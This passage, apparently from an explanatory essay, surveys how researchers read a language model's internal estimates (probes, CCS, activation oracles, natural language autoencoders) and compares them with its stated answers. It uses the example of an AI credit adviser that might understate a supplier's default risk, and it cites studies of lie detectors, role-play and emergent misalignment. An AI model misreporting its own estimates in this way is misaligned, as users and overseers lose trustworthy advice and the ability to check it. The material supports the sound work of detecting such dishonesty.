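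Now the adviser reads the casting supplier's accounts, gives no weight to the industry, and arrives at 5% because the company has hardly any debt. The probe gives 20%. The firm calculates a gap of −15 points and suspects the adviser of favouring the supplier. But the adviser reported the 5% it had worked out, and the 20% reflects the researchers' 120 companies rather than the adviser's own estimate.

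The accuracy test would not catch this. The coherence test might not either, because after some training on rephrased questions, the probe would read 80% for survival. The uniformity test would catch it only if researchers tried other industries. A simple check is to score the probe on foundries alone, where a reading based on industry has an AUROC of 0.5. Passing that check is not enough, because the probe might be reading the debt figure, which the model could have registered without using it in its estimate.

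Herrmann and Levinstein compare their conditions with those Harding proposed for grammatical properties, which include the requirement that a representation could in principle be wrong. This requirement helps with the foundry case. When a foundry has excellent finances, the internal state that marks it as a foundry is still correct. The only error is in the probe's mapping from "foundry" to "20%", which was never part of the model's computation.

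To test directly whether the adviser uses the industry information, researchers would have to alter that information inside the model and watch what the adviser does, but the result can be hard to interpret. If they change "foundry" to "haulage", the adviser will start writing about lorries, and researchers will learn nothing about risk from that. Grammar is easier to test because the expected effect is clear. Changing a noun from plural to singular should make the model write "is" instead of "are". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on what else influences the model's output, which nobody fully understands.

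### The model's view, or a prediction of the analyst's

A quantity that the model uses may still not be its own estimate. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can probably predict what a credit analyst would conclude from a set of accounts. If analysts rated its answers in post-training, it may well rely on that prediction when it advises people.

This is the ambiguity in ARC's thought experiment about the guarded diamond. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that translates the AI's own picture of the situation a "direct translator", and one that works out what a person would conclude a "human simulator". They imagine both the AI and the person reasoning with a network of linked variables. The adviser's network might include every loan and who guaranteed it, while the analyst's has a single variable for whether the company has borrowed too much. A direct translator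 would calculate that variable from the adviser's network, whereas a human simulator would calculate it by applying the analyst's reasoning to only what the analyst can see.

The two give the same answer whenever the analyst's reasoning works.

| Supplier | Situation | Adviser's estimate of default risk | Analyst's likely estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steady profits, no debt | 3% | 3% |
| B | Two years of losses, overdue loans | 60% | 60% |
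| C | Steady profits, but has guaranteed the loans of a failing sister company through a chain of subsidiaries | 20% | 5% |

Researchers can label suppliers like A and B with confidence, but a probe fitted to them could have found either column. The firm wants a probe for cases like supplier C. If the probe has found the analyst's column, it will read 5% for C. The adviser's stated figure is also 5%, so the gap will appear to be zero.

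Mistaken labels make this worse. If analysts labelled some cases like C as safe, a human simulator would reproduce their mistakes and fit the labels better than a direct translator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both results for AI systems trained on an evaluator's feedback. They separate truthful answers from honest ones much as Evans and colleagues did, and count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world. Under suitable conditions, truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so rewarding true answers might seem to be a way to produce honesty.

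However, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system could learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations.

The second theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It covers only training methods that don't favour one equally capable system over another. It doesn't cover a method that uses internal states to choose between them, so it doesn't rule out probes. But a probe fitted to human judgements has the same ambiguity. The proofs also assume that the AI and the humans divide the world into the same variables, whereas an AI adviser might represent a company's finances without any variable that corresponds to "overborrowed".

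Default risk has an advantage here because the labels can come from events instead of analysts. Companies whose collapse surprised analysts would help separate the two columns, but there may be few of them. If analysts missed the trouble at 10 of 1,000 past suppliers, only 1% of the labels would help, and a fitting procedure could easily treat those as noise. Researchers would do better to collect such cases deliberately.

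### Labels that record what people know

Correct labels can also misrepresent a model's own estimate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that researchers label statements according to human knowledge and then treat those labels as the model's own. For example, the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no estimate of whether the statement is true, but the label still puts its activations in the "false" class.

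With suppliers, this can make an honest mistake look like bias. Suppose the true risk is 20%, but the adviser estimates and reports 5% because it failed to connect two facts in the documents. A probe heavily trained on actual defaults might connect them itself and give 15%. The firm would then find a reporting gap of −10 points, even though the adviser reported its estimate exactly. Making a probe more accurate about defaults can therefore make it a worse measure of the model's estimate, because it pulls *m* towards *t* and moves some of the belief error into the reporting gap.

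Herrmann and Levinstein partly avoid this by requiring accuracy only on questions where we have good reason to expect the model to have the right answer. That works for questions about capital cities, but it is harder to say what a model should conclude about a mid-sized foundry.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object that most probes can classify statements only as true or false. They propose a third class, for statements where the model has too little support for either the claim or its negation. Their method trains one classifier for each class and combines the three, and it can return more than one label when the evidence is unclear. They tested it on 16 open models with statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, including some about unfamiliar names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They found that the third class had a signal distinct from those for truth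 and falsehood, and that the signal for falsehood was not just the reverse of the signal for truth. Common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

For the firm, a reading of 50% from an ordinary probe could mean that the model estimates a 50% chance of default, that it has no estimate, or that the probe cannot detect its estimate. If the model has no estimate but confidently states "5%", it made that number up. This is bad advice, but its bias cannot be measured by subtracting the model's internal estimate, because there is none.

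The third class doesn't fit forecasts perfectly. If "true" and "false" each require 80% support, a careful estimate of 50% falls into the same class as complete ignorance. Made-up names are also an easier case than real companies, because we can be sure that the model knows nothing about a made-up name.

### Role-play and default belief

A model can also play a character. The manufacturer might consult the adviser on the supplier's own website, where the operator has instructed it to act as a sales representative. The adviser could then understate the risk while its internal estimate stays the same, or the role could change the estimate.

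Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found examples where a model seemed to be playing a role and others where it seemed to be stating what it believed. One prompt from an honesty test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Its reply read like a scene from a novel and even described its own posture, so the model was probably not trying to fool anyone. Across such prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its normal identity. But when the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed the model's belief about what it was.

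Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play 10 historical figures and 5 generic characters from various eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In a separate test, they attributed such a claim to the model, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim.

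A system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the conversation, was enough to make the model identify as the character every time, but the probe's scores changed little. Training had a range of effects:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Fuller character training, based on a written account of the character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
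| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment happens when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. Sturgeon and colleagues included it for comparison and scored it on different statements. The 0.28 figure is for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible.

These results suggest that sales instructions in a prompt would leave the adviser's estimate mostly intact, while extensive training as a salesman might not. However, the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after training on example answers, but they had scored about 0.38 before it, already far above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. They did find that the score predicted behaviour to some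 extent, with models defending about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

Their main test also placed the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the model would have made them itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead used 8,916 answers written by three open models. The models gave half of them as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and count any answer that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing.

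On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the existing probes distinguished the two sets of answers fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer had followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character instruction, some probes did much worse. The AUROC of one probe, which uses the model's reaction to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning that it usually ranked the flat-earther's claims as more honest than the truth.

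One likely reason is that many probes had learned to detect whether an answer complied with what the model was supposed to do. In their training data, the true answers were often also the compliant ones. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and comparing the probes' scores for "(13)" and "[11]". On questions like this, all but one of the existing probes tended to score the wrong answer in the right brackets higher, and the exception gave reversed readings elsewhere. They then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions called for a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama with the shared character instruction, and never below 0.90 on any of the three models.

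The firm would want a probe like this for an adviser under sales instructions, but there are two reasons for caution. First, on Gemma 4, one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for confounders almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character instruction, so there must be confounders that nobody has identified. Second, the researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so its default belief always matched the truth. Their results therefore can't show whether the new probe would track the model's estimate or the truth where the two differ, as they may for the supplier.

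### Whose estimate is the salesman's?

Suppose that the internal estimate of default risk is 20% when the adviser reads the documents as an ordinary assistant, and 8% when it reads them as a salesman. As a salesman it says 5%. The difference between its statement and the ordinary assistant's estimate then has two parts:

$$5 - 20 = (5 - 8) + (8 - 20)$$

The salesman misreports its estimate by only 3 points, and the role accounts for the other 12. Someone who wants to know whether the adviser is lying might care mainly about the 3 points, but the firm should care about all 15, since it gets the same bad advice either way. Von Klinski and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring lies against the default belief.

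The comparison is fair only if both readings use the same evidence. If the sales instructions include the supplier's order book, the salesman may have good grounds for a lower estimate. The ordinary assistant is also a character shaped by post-training, so it isn't a neutral judge. If post-training made it too optimistic about suppliers, this comparison won't reveal that.

In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask a broader version of the question: which entity would a language model's mental states belong to, if it has any? One candidate is the model itself, but the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different conversations. They favour three other candidates: the model as it runs in one conversation, a character within one conversation, and a character that recurs across many conversations.

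In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A reading from one conversation is therefore an imperfect guide to advice given in another, even when the documents are identical. Researchers who want to explain one piece of advice should read the activations from the conversation that produced it, while those who want to measure a general tendency should average readings over many conversations.

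### If models have no beliefs

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Natural selection favored ancestors who had more descendants, and humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because it helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of which claims are true could help a model predict text.

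Birch objects for a different reason, that nothing in a conversation with a model lasts long enough to hold a belief. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and he calls the character a user seems to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin answer that models also pass internal information forward. When Llama 3 70B predicts the word after a 100-token passage, it can draw on stored results from every earlier token at each of its 80 layers.

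Smith and colleagues accept that models can have beliefs but doubt that anyone can determine what they are. As in Ilinov and colleagues' model, choices alone do not separate beliefs from preferences. Biologists can infer an animal's beliefs from its choices because they have a fair idea of what it wants, but nobody is as sure what a language model wants. People also catch liars by watching what they do, but a model that only writes text takes no other actions to watch. An adviser that can place orders or move money would give researchers more evidence.

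The firm can measure the reporting gap without settling whether a model really has beliefs. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. On that view, the measurement requires only a quantity that stays stable when researchers ask in different ways and that guides the model's behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that capable models have something like this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the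 most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Allowing two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and were often more reluctant to act when the same choice was framed as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of this and still refuse to call the number a belief. What the number represents matters more to the firm. A model's prediction of how pleased the user will be could also be stable and guide behaviour, so the accuracy and coherence conditions are still needed to link a reading to default risk.

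Smolin and Wilder also inferred their number only from what the models said and chose, in tasks that gave the models no obvious reason to favour one answer. In the best models, a single question asking for the probability captured over 90% of the number's predictive power, so a probe may add little for tasks like these. But an adviser that favours the supplier might shift all 16 answers in the same direction, which would also bias the number inferred from them.

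## How an internal estimate is read

If an adviser shifts all its answers in the supplier's favour, the firm needs a reading that doesn't depend on what the adviser writes. Several methods provide one, and they require different levels of access to the model. Those that need the least access use the scores the model gives to possible answers, which some vendors supply along with the text. Most use activations, which only the developer or someone running an open model can record. The newest also need a second model trained to describe activations in words.

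### Scores and forced answers

The logit margin requires the least access to the model. In the earlier example, "Yes, it will default" scored 1.4 and "No" scored 2.1, so the margin was −0.7 and the implied probability of default was about 33%. Part of that margin may come from a general tendency to answer "Yes", which the firm can detect by also asking whether the supplier will survive. If the margin for survival is +2.1, a shift of 0.7 towards "Yes" explains both results, since −1.4 + 0.7 = −0.7 and 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1. Without the shift, the margin for default is −1.4 and the implied probability is about 20%.

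Burns and colleagues corrected for the same habit by moving the threshold until half of a model's answers were "Yes", which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. That works when half of the right answers are "Yes", but far fewer than half of suppliers default.

The margin gives more detail than a plain yes or no, but it still measures the model's answer. If post-training pushed the adviser towards "No", the margin moved too. The belief measure in the marketplace experiment has the same weakness. The margin is still worth recording, because the extra access a probe needs is justified only if the probe outperforms the margin.

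Models that reason before they answer raise another difficulty, because their scores for "Yes" and "No" come after a long argument that may simply justify one of them. Researchers can force an early answer by supplying an empty reasoning section and the start of the answer, which the model then continues. Sarfati and colleagues did this with the larger of their two forecasting models. A single pass gave them the probabilities of complete candidate answers, which closely matched the frequencies from repeated sampling (a correlation of 0.98). The spread of probability over the eight most likely answers also indicated how reliable a forecast was. After reasoning, the model was right about 56% of the time on the third of questions with the least spread, and 13% of the time on the third with the most.

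Reasoning changed these forecasts little. It raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and barely changed stated confidence. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

On other tasks, the answer depends more on the reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could decode the final answer from the activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult, multi-step science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. So if the adviser's forced answer is 20% and its answer after reasoning is 5%, the difference isn't necessarily bias, because the reasoning may have accounted for a parent company's guarantee that really lowers the risk.

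### From activations to a probability

A logistic probe converts activations into a probability with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer and one position, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *x* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A program fits the probe by searching for the *w* and *b* that give the lowest average penalty on cases with known outcomes. The penalty is −ln *p* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't, so a reading of 20% gets a penalty of 1.61 if the supplier defaults and 0.22 if it survives. The average penalty is lowest when the readings match the actual frequencies, so a well-fitted probe gives usable probabilities.

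The weights of a difference-of-means probe are the model's average activations for companies that defaulted minus its average activations for those that survived. This probe is cruder than a logistic probe, but it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training cases. With 2,560 activations per token and only 500 companies, some set of weights will nearly always separate the defaulters from the survivors perfectly, even with random labels. A logistic probe's perfect performance on the training cases is therefore no evidence that the model represents default risk.

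### Reading the supplier step by step

Researchers would start with questions that give the adviser no reason to favor a particular answer, with no contract about to be signed and nobody in the prompt hoping for a certain result. They could collect several hundred companies already known to have defaulted or survived, show the adviser each company's accounts from three years earlier, and ask how likely it was to default. They should leave out famous collapses, because the adviser might remember the outcome instead of assessing the accounts.

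Researchers would then run the model on each prompt and save its activations. The last token of the question is a sensible place to record them, since the model has processed the whole prompt by then but hasn't started to answer. If researchers recorded activations after the model had written "5%", the probe might just pick up that written number.

It is hard to know in advance which layer to read, so researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on companies they set aside for this choice. They then need a third set of companies for the final test, because the best of many probes will tend to look better than it is on the companies used to choose it. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, searched 756 combinations of 36 layers, seven positions and three types of probe.

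Fitting a difference-of-means probe takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose that a token had just two activations and there were four training companies:

| Company | Outcome | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 4, 1 | 7 |
| B | Defaulted | 2, 1 | 3 |
| C | Survived | 0, 2 | −2 |
| D | Survived | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Casting supplier | Unknown | 1.6, 2.2 | 1 |

The defaulters average (3, 1) and the survivors average (1, 2), so the weights are (2, −1). The casting supplier's score is 2 × 1.6 − 2.2 = 1, which is on the survivors' side of the midpoint at 2.5.

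To compare the supplier's score of 1 with the adviser's stated risk, researchers would convert the score to a probability. They would first fit a line from scores to log-odds on some more companies. If the line is 0.8 × score − 2.2, the supplier's log-odds are −1.4, which is a default risk of about 20%. The adviser's stated risk is 5%, so the reporting gap is 5 − 20 = −15 percentage points.

Before they trust the 20%, researchers should test the probe on an industry left out of the fitting. They might fit it on retailers, builders and haulage companies, and check whether it ranks foundries correctly and whether about 20% of the foundries with readings near 20% defaulted. Even if 8 of 40 such foundries defaulted, matching the probe's estimate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

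They should also subtract whatever gap remains when nothing is at stake. If the adviser's statements about the old companies average 4 points below the probe's readings, only 11 of the 15 points need an explanation specific to this supplier. The other 4 may come from the probe or from the adviser's general optimism.

The labels used to train the probe determine what it measures. A probe trained on actual defaults predicts defaults, possibly better than the adviser does. Researchers could instead train it on the probabilities the adviser states on the no-stakes questions. The reading would then be closer to what the adviser would say if it had no reason to shade its answer, including any good-faith mistakes. This only works if the adviser answers honestly when nothing is at stake. If post-training biased every answer, the labels would contain that bias too.

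### Probes for quantities

The firm may also want to know a quantity, such as how many days a delivery will take. A regression probe predicts it as *w* · *x* + *b*. Researchers often fit the probe to the logarithm of the quantity, so that a 10% error counts equally for small and large values.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted such probes to the activations at the last token of a written number. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the typical error was about 2.3% on simple artificial prompts and 19% on text from scientific papers. The second figure is more realistic, and an error that large limits what a single reading can show. If the adviser promises delivery in 30 days and the probe reads 39, the promise is 23% lower than the reading, which is not much more than a typical error.

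The models often failed to use information that probes found in their activations. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² (570) or 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while a logistic probe on their activations picked the larger number 93% to 99% of the time. Two of the models almost always named whichever number came second. No one benefits from a wrong answer to such a question, so a gap between a model's internal estimate and its answer can arise without any motive to mislead.

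This comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on labelled comparisons while the models had only one worked example. After ordinary fine-tuning on the task, the models' own answers were right 92% of the time on average, and 95% if the training also rewarded activations from which a probe could read the comparison. Some of the original gap therefore came from the models' lack of practice. The regression probes also depended on the format of their training data. A probe fitted to one notation explained only about half or less of the variation in the other, but a probe fitted to both explained nearly all of it. Yuchi and colleagues note that their probes show what the models represent but not how they use it.

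### Reading a whole passage

A single token's activations carry information about the earlier text, but in compressed form. The adviser might notice an overdue loan on page 3 of the accounts and keep only a trace of it by the end. Pooling probes therefore combine the activations from every token. Put these in a table *X* with one row for each of *N* tokens. The three kinds of pooling that Sarfati and colleagues used are

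$$\phi_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i,\qquad \phi_{\text{attn}}=X^{\top}\text{softmax}(Xq),\qquad \phi_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR)$$

Mean pooling averages the signal across tokens. If one of three tokens has a warning signal of 3 and the others have 0, the average is 1. In a long document with only one such token, the average would be close to 0. Attention pooling learns a list of weights *q* that determine how much each token counts. If the warning token gets 80% of the weight in the three-token example, the result is 2.4.

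Covariance pooling records which patterns of activations occur on the same token. Suppose one pattern marks debt and another marks lateness. In one company's accounts, both appear on the same token ("overdue loan"), and in another's they appear on different tokens ("loan" and "late delivery"). The average of each pattern is the same for both companies, but the average product of the two patterns differs, because it is above zero only when they share a token. The probe learns the tables *L* and *R*, which select the patterns to multiply.

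### The forecasting study

Sarfati and colleagues applied these probes to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small forecasting version of the open model Qwen3-8B. The questions came from OpenForesight, a collection of open-ended questions, each usually accompanied by about five news articles. For each question, the model reasoned, gave a short answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right. It was right about 37% of the time, but its average confidence was about 50%.

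The probe predicted whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct. In the supplier case, the adviser would answer "no default" with 95% confidence, and the probe might give that answer an 80% chance of being correct. The researchers fitted probes on forecasts for the training questions and tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 other questions. Layers 19 to 24 of the model's 36 were the most informative. Even at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, a probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.76. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were overconfident, so the researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21, which they read late in the reasoning.

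They repeated the test on two models of different sizes that they had not trained for forecasting, GLM-4.7-Flash with a mean-pooling probe and GLM-4.5-Air with an attention probe.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
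| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were better calibrated on all three models. On Eternis-Forecaster, the advantage also held for two sets of questions from other news sources, although it was smaller (0.064 against 0.089 for sports news, and 0.140 against 0.178 for questions based on Al Jazeera). The researchers seem to have picked the layer 21 probe using its results on the same 302 questions that they report, which may make the 0.044 look slightly better than it should. For the GLM models, they chose the probe using separate questions.

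Better calibration does not show that the probe found the model's own estimate. The probe learned from thousands of outcomes, and those labels alone could teach it to correct for overconfidence. Eternis-Forecaster's answers were right 70% of the time at a stated confidence of 0.93, and 44% of the time at 0.75. Replacing the stated numbers with 0.70 and 0.44 would remove the calibration error at both points without changing the ranking of the forecasts or, therefore, the AUROC. The probe's AUROC was no better than that of the stated confidence, so this kind of rescaling might achieve much of the probe's improvement in calibration.

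The researchers did try rescaling in a separate test on mathematics problems, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After rescaling, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

If a forecaster gives a probability of 75% and the probe reads 44%, the forecaster may still believe the 75%, and the difference may be a correction that the probe learned from the outcomes.

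The GLM results are harder to explain this way, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the forecasts can improve their AUROC. Some of the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which could have distorted the comparison. After the researchers removed such cases, the probe's advantage rose from 0.092 to 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) but fell from 0.099 to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that includes zero. This suggests that, at least in the larger model, the activations contained information about which forecasts were right that the stated confidence left out, though the comparison doesn't show whether the model used that information.

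The researchers also recorded how the reading of an attention probe at layer 20 changed during the article-removal test described earlier. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the written reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the forecast. The correlation was 0.57 for changes in the probe's reading, although that figure also includes 489 cases in which the researchers added a fabricated article. In the 107 cases where the forecast shifted noticeably and the reasoning did not, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. It moved by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.088 in similar cases where the reasoning did change.

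For the manufacturer, such a probe could reveal that one flattering article had shifted the adviser's forecast, even though the adviser never mentioned the article. It would not show that the adviser was misreporting its estimate. In most of the 107 cases, the stated estimate and the internal reading moved together, but the model left out the reason for the change.

### Reading without labels

All these probes require cases with known answers, which people may not have for the questions that matter most. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so it doesn't require known answers.

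Researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations at the last token of both versions. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. They then fit a probe with the same formula as a logistic one, but with a loss that contains no labels. If *p*⁺ is its reading for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ its reading for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

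$$L=\left[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\right]^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

The first term is low when the two readings add up to 1. The second is low when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

| Reading for "Yes" | Reading for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
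| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final reading is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.35 for the second row. The loss doesn't determine whether a high reading means "Yes" or "No", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one. A probe trained with labels was still more accurate, at 83.7% against 71.2% for CCS.

CCS is also a poor fit for forecasts. If the supplier's true risk is 20%, consistent readings of 0.2 and 0.8 still give a loss of 0.04, which the probe could lower by moving to 0 and 1. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) warns that CCS scores are not probabilities in the ordinary sense. Subtracting a CCS score from a stated risk of 5% would give a number with no clear meaning.

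Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could read 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever the company is a foundry, and the reverse for every other company. It would be fully consistent and fully confident, so its loss would be zero, even though it contains no information about default. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any CCS probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

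The theorems show that such probes exist, and the experiments showed that training can find them. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the fitted probes perfectly distinguished the two added words. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to identify her opinion. The equivalent for the manufacturer would be a probe that tracks the opinion of a manager quoted in the documents.

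Later research has not solved this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Its labels were right 90.9% of the time on a benchmark of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that similar methods still tend to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most of these methods identified political leaning well but truth poorly, even when prompted for truth.

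They also tested a probe trained on labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of two numbers, hoping it would work on harder questions. It was not reliable either, and combining different methods helped only partly. Two of their other tests closely resemble the supplier problem. In one, nearly all the training examples belonged to a single class, as they would if few suppliers default. In the other, some questions had no definite answer, and a good method should have returned low confidence on them. None of the methods did well on every test.

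### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what researchers fitted it to detect. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in plain language, at first for narrow tasks such as answering questions about a model's instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model under study, the oracle, to answer questions about recorded activations, which they inserted into its prompt in place of ordinary tokens. They used about a million training examples. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

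The firm could ask an oracle whether the adviser expects the supplier to default, but should not ask it for a percentage. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on a secret-word task. Asking the oracle to write down a number gave no useful signal. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and compare the oracle's scores for each. For the supplier, the list might be "low risk", "moderate risk" and "high risk", but nobody knows whether the result also holds for forecasts. If the oracle doesn't mention a risk, that is only weak evidence that the adviser did not consider it, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

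Oracles still depend on someone thinking of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that works without one. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector, the full list of activations at one layer and token, into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. After training, the descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

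The descriptions are mainly useful because they can suggest explanations nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of the model's internal computation supported this. For an adviser with a suspicious gap, a description might mention that the supplier owns the website where the conversation takes place.

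These methods can't yet supply the estimate itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect whether a model suspected it was in a test, and they stress that the percentages only allow comparisons between conditions. A score of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens of description for every token it examines.

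The descriptions also contain many false details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 version's claims about the text were accurate 64% of the time for broad themes but only 24% of the time for specific details. The same analysis trained a small autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a true description. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by training one model to turn activations back into text and having a separate model answer questions from that text alone.

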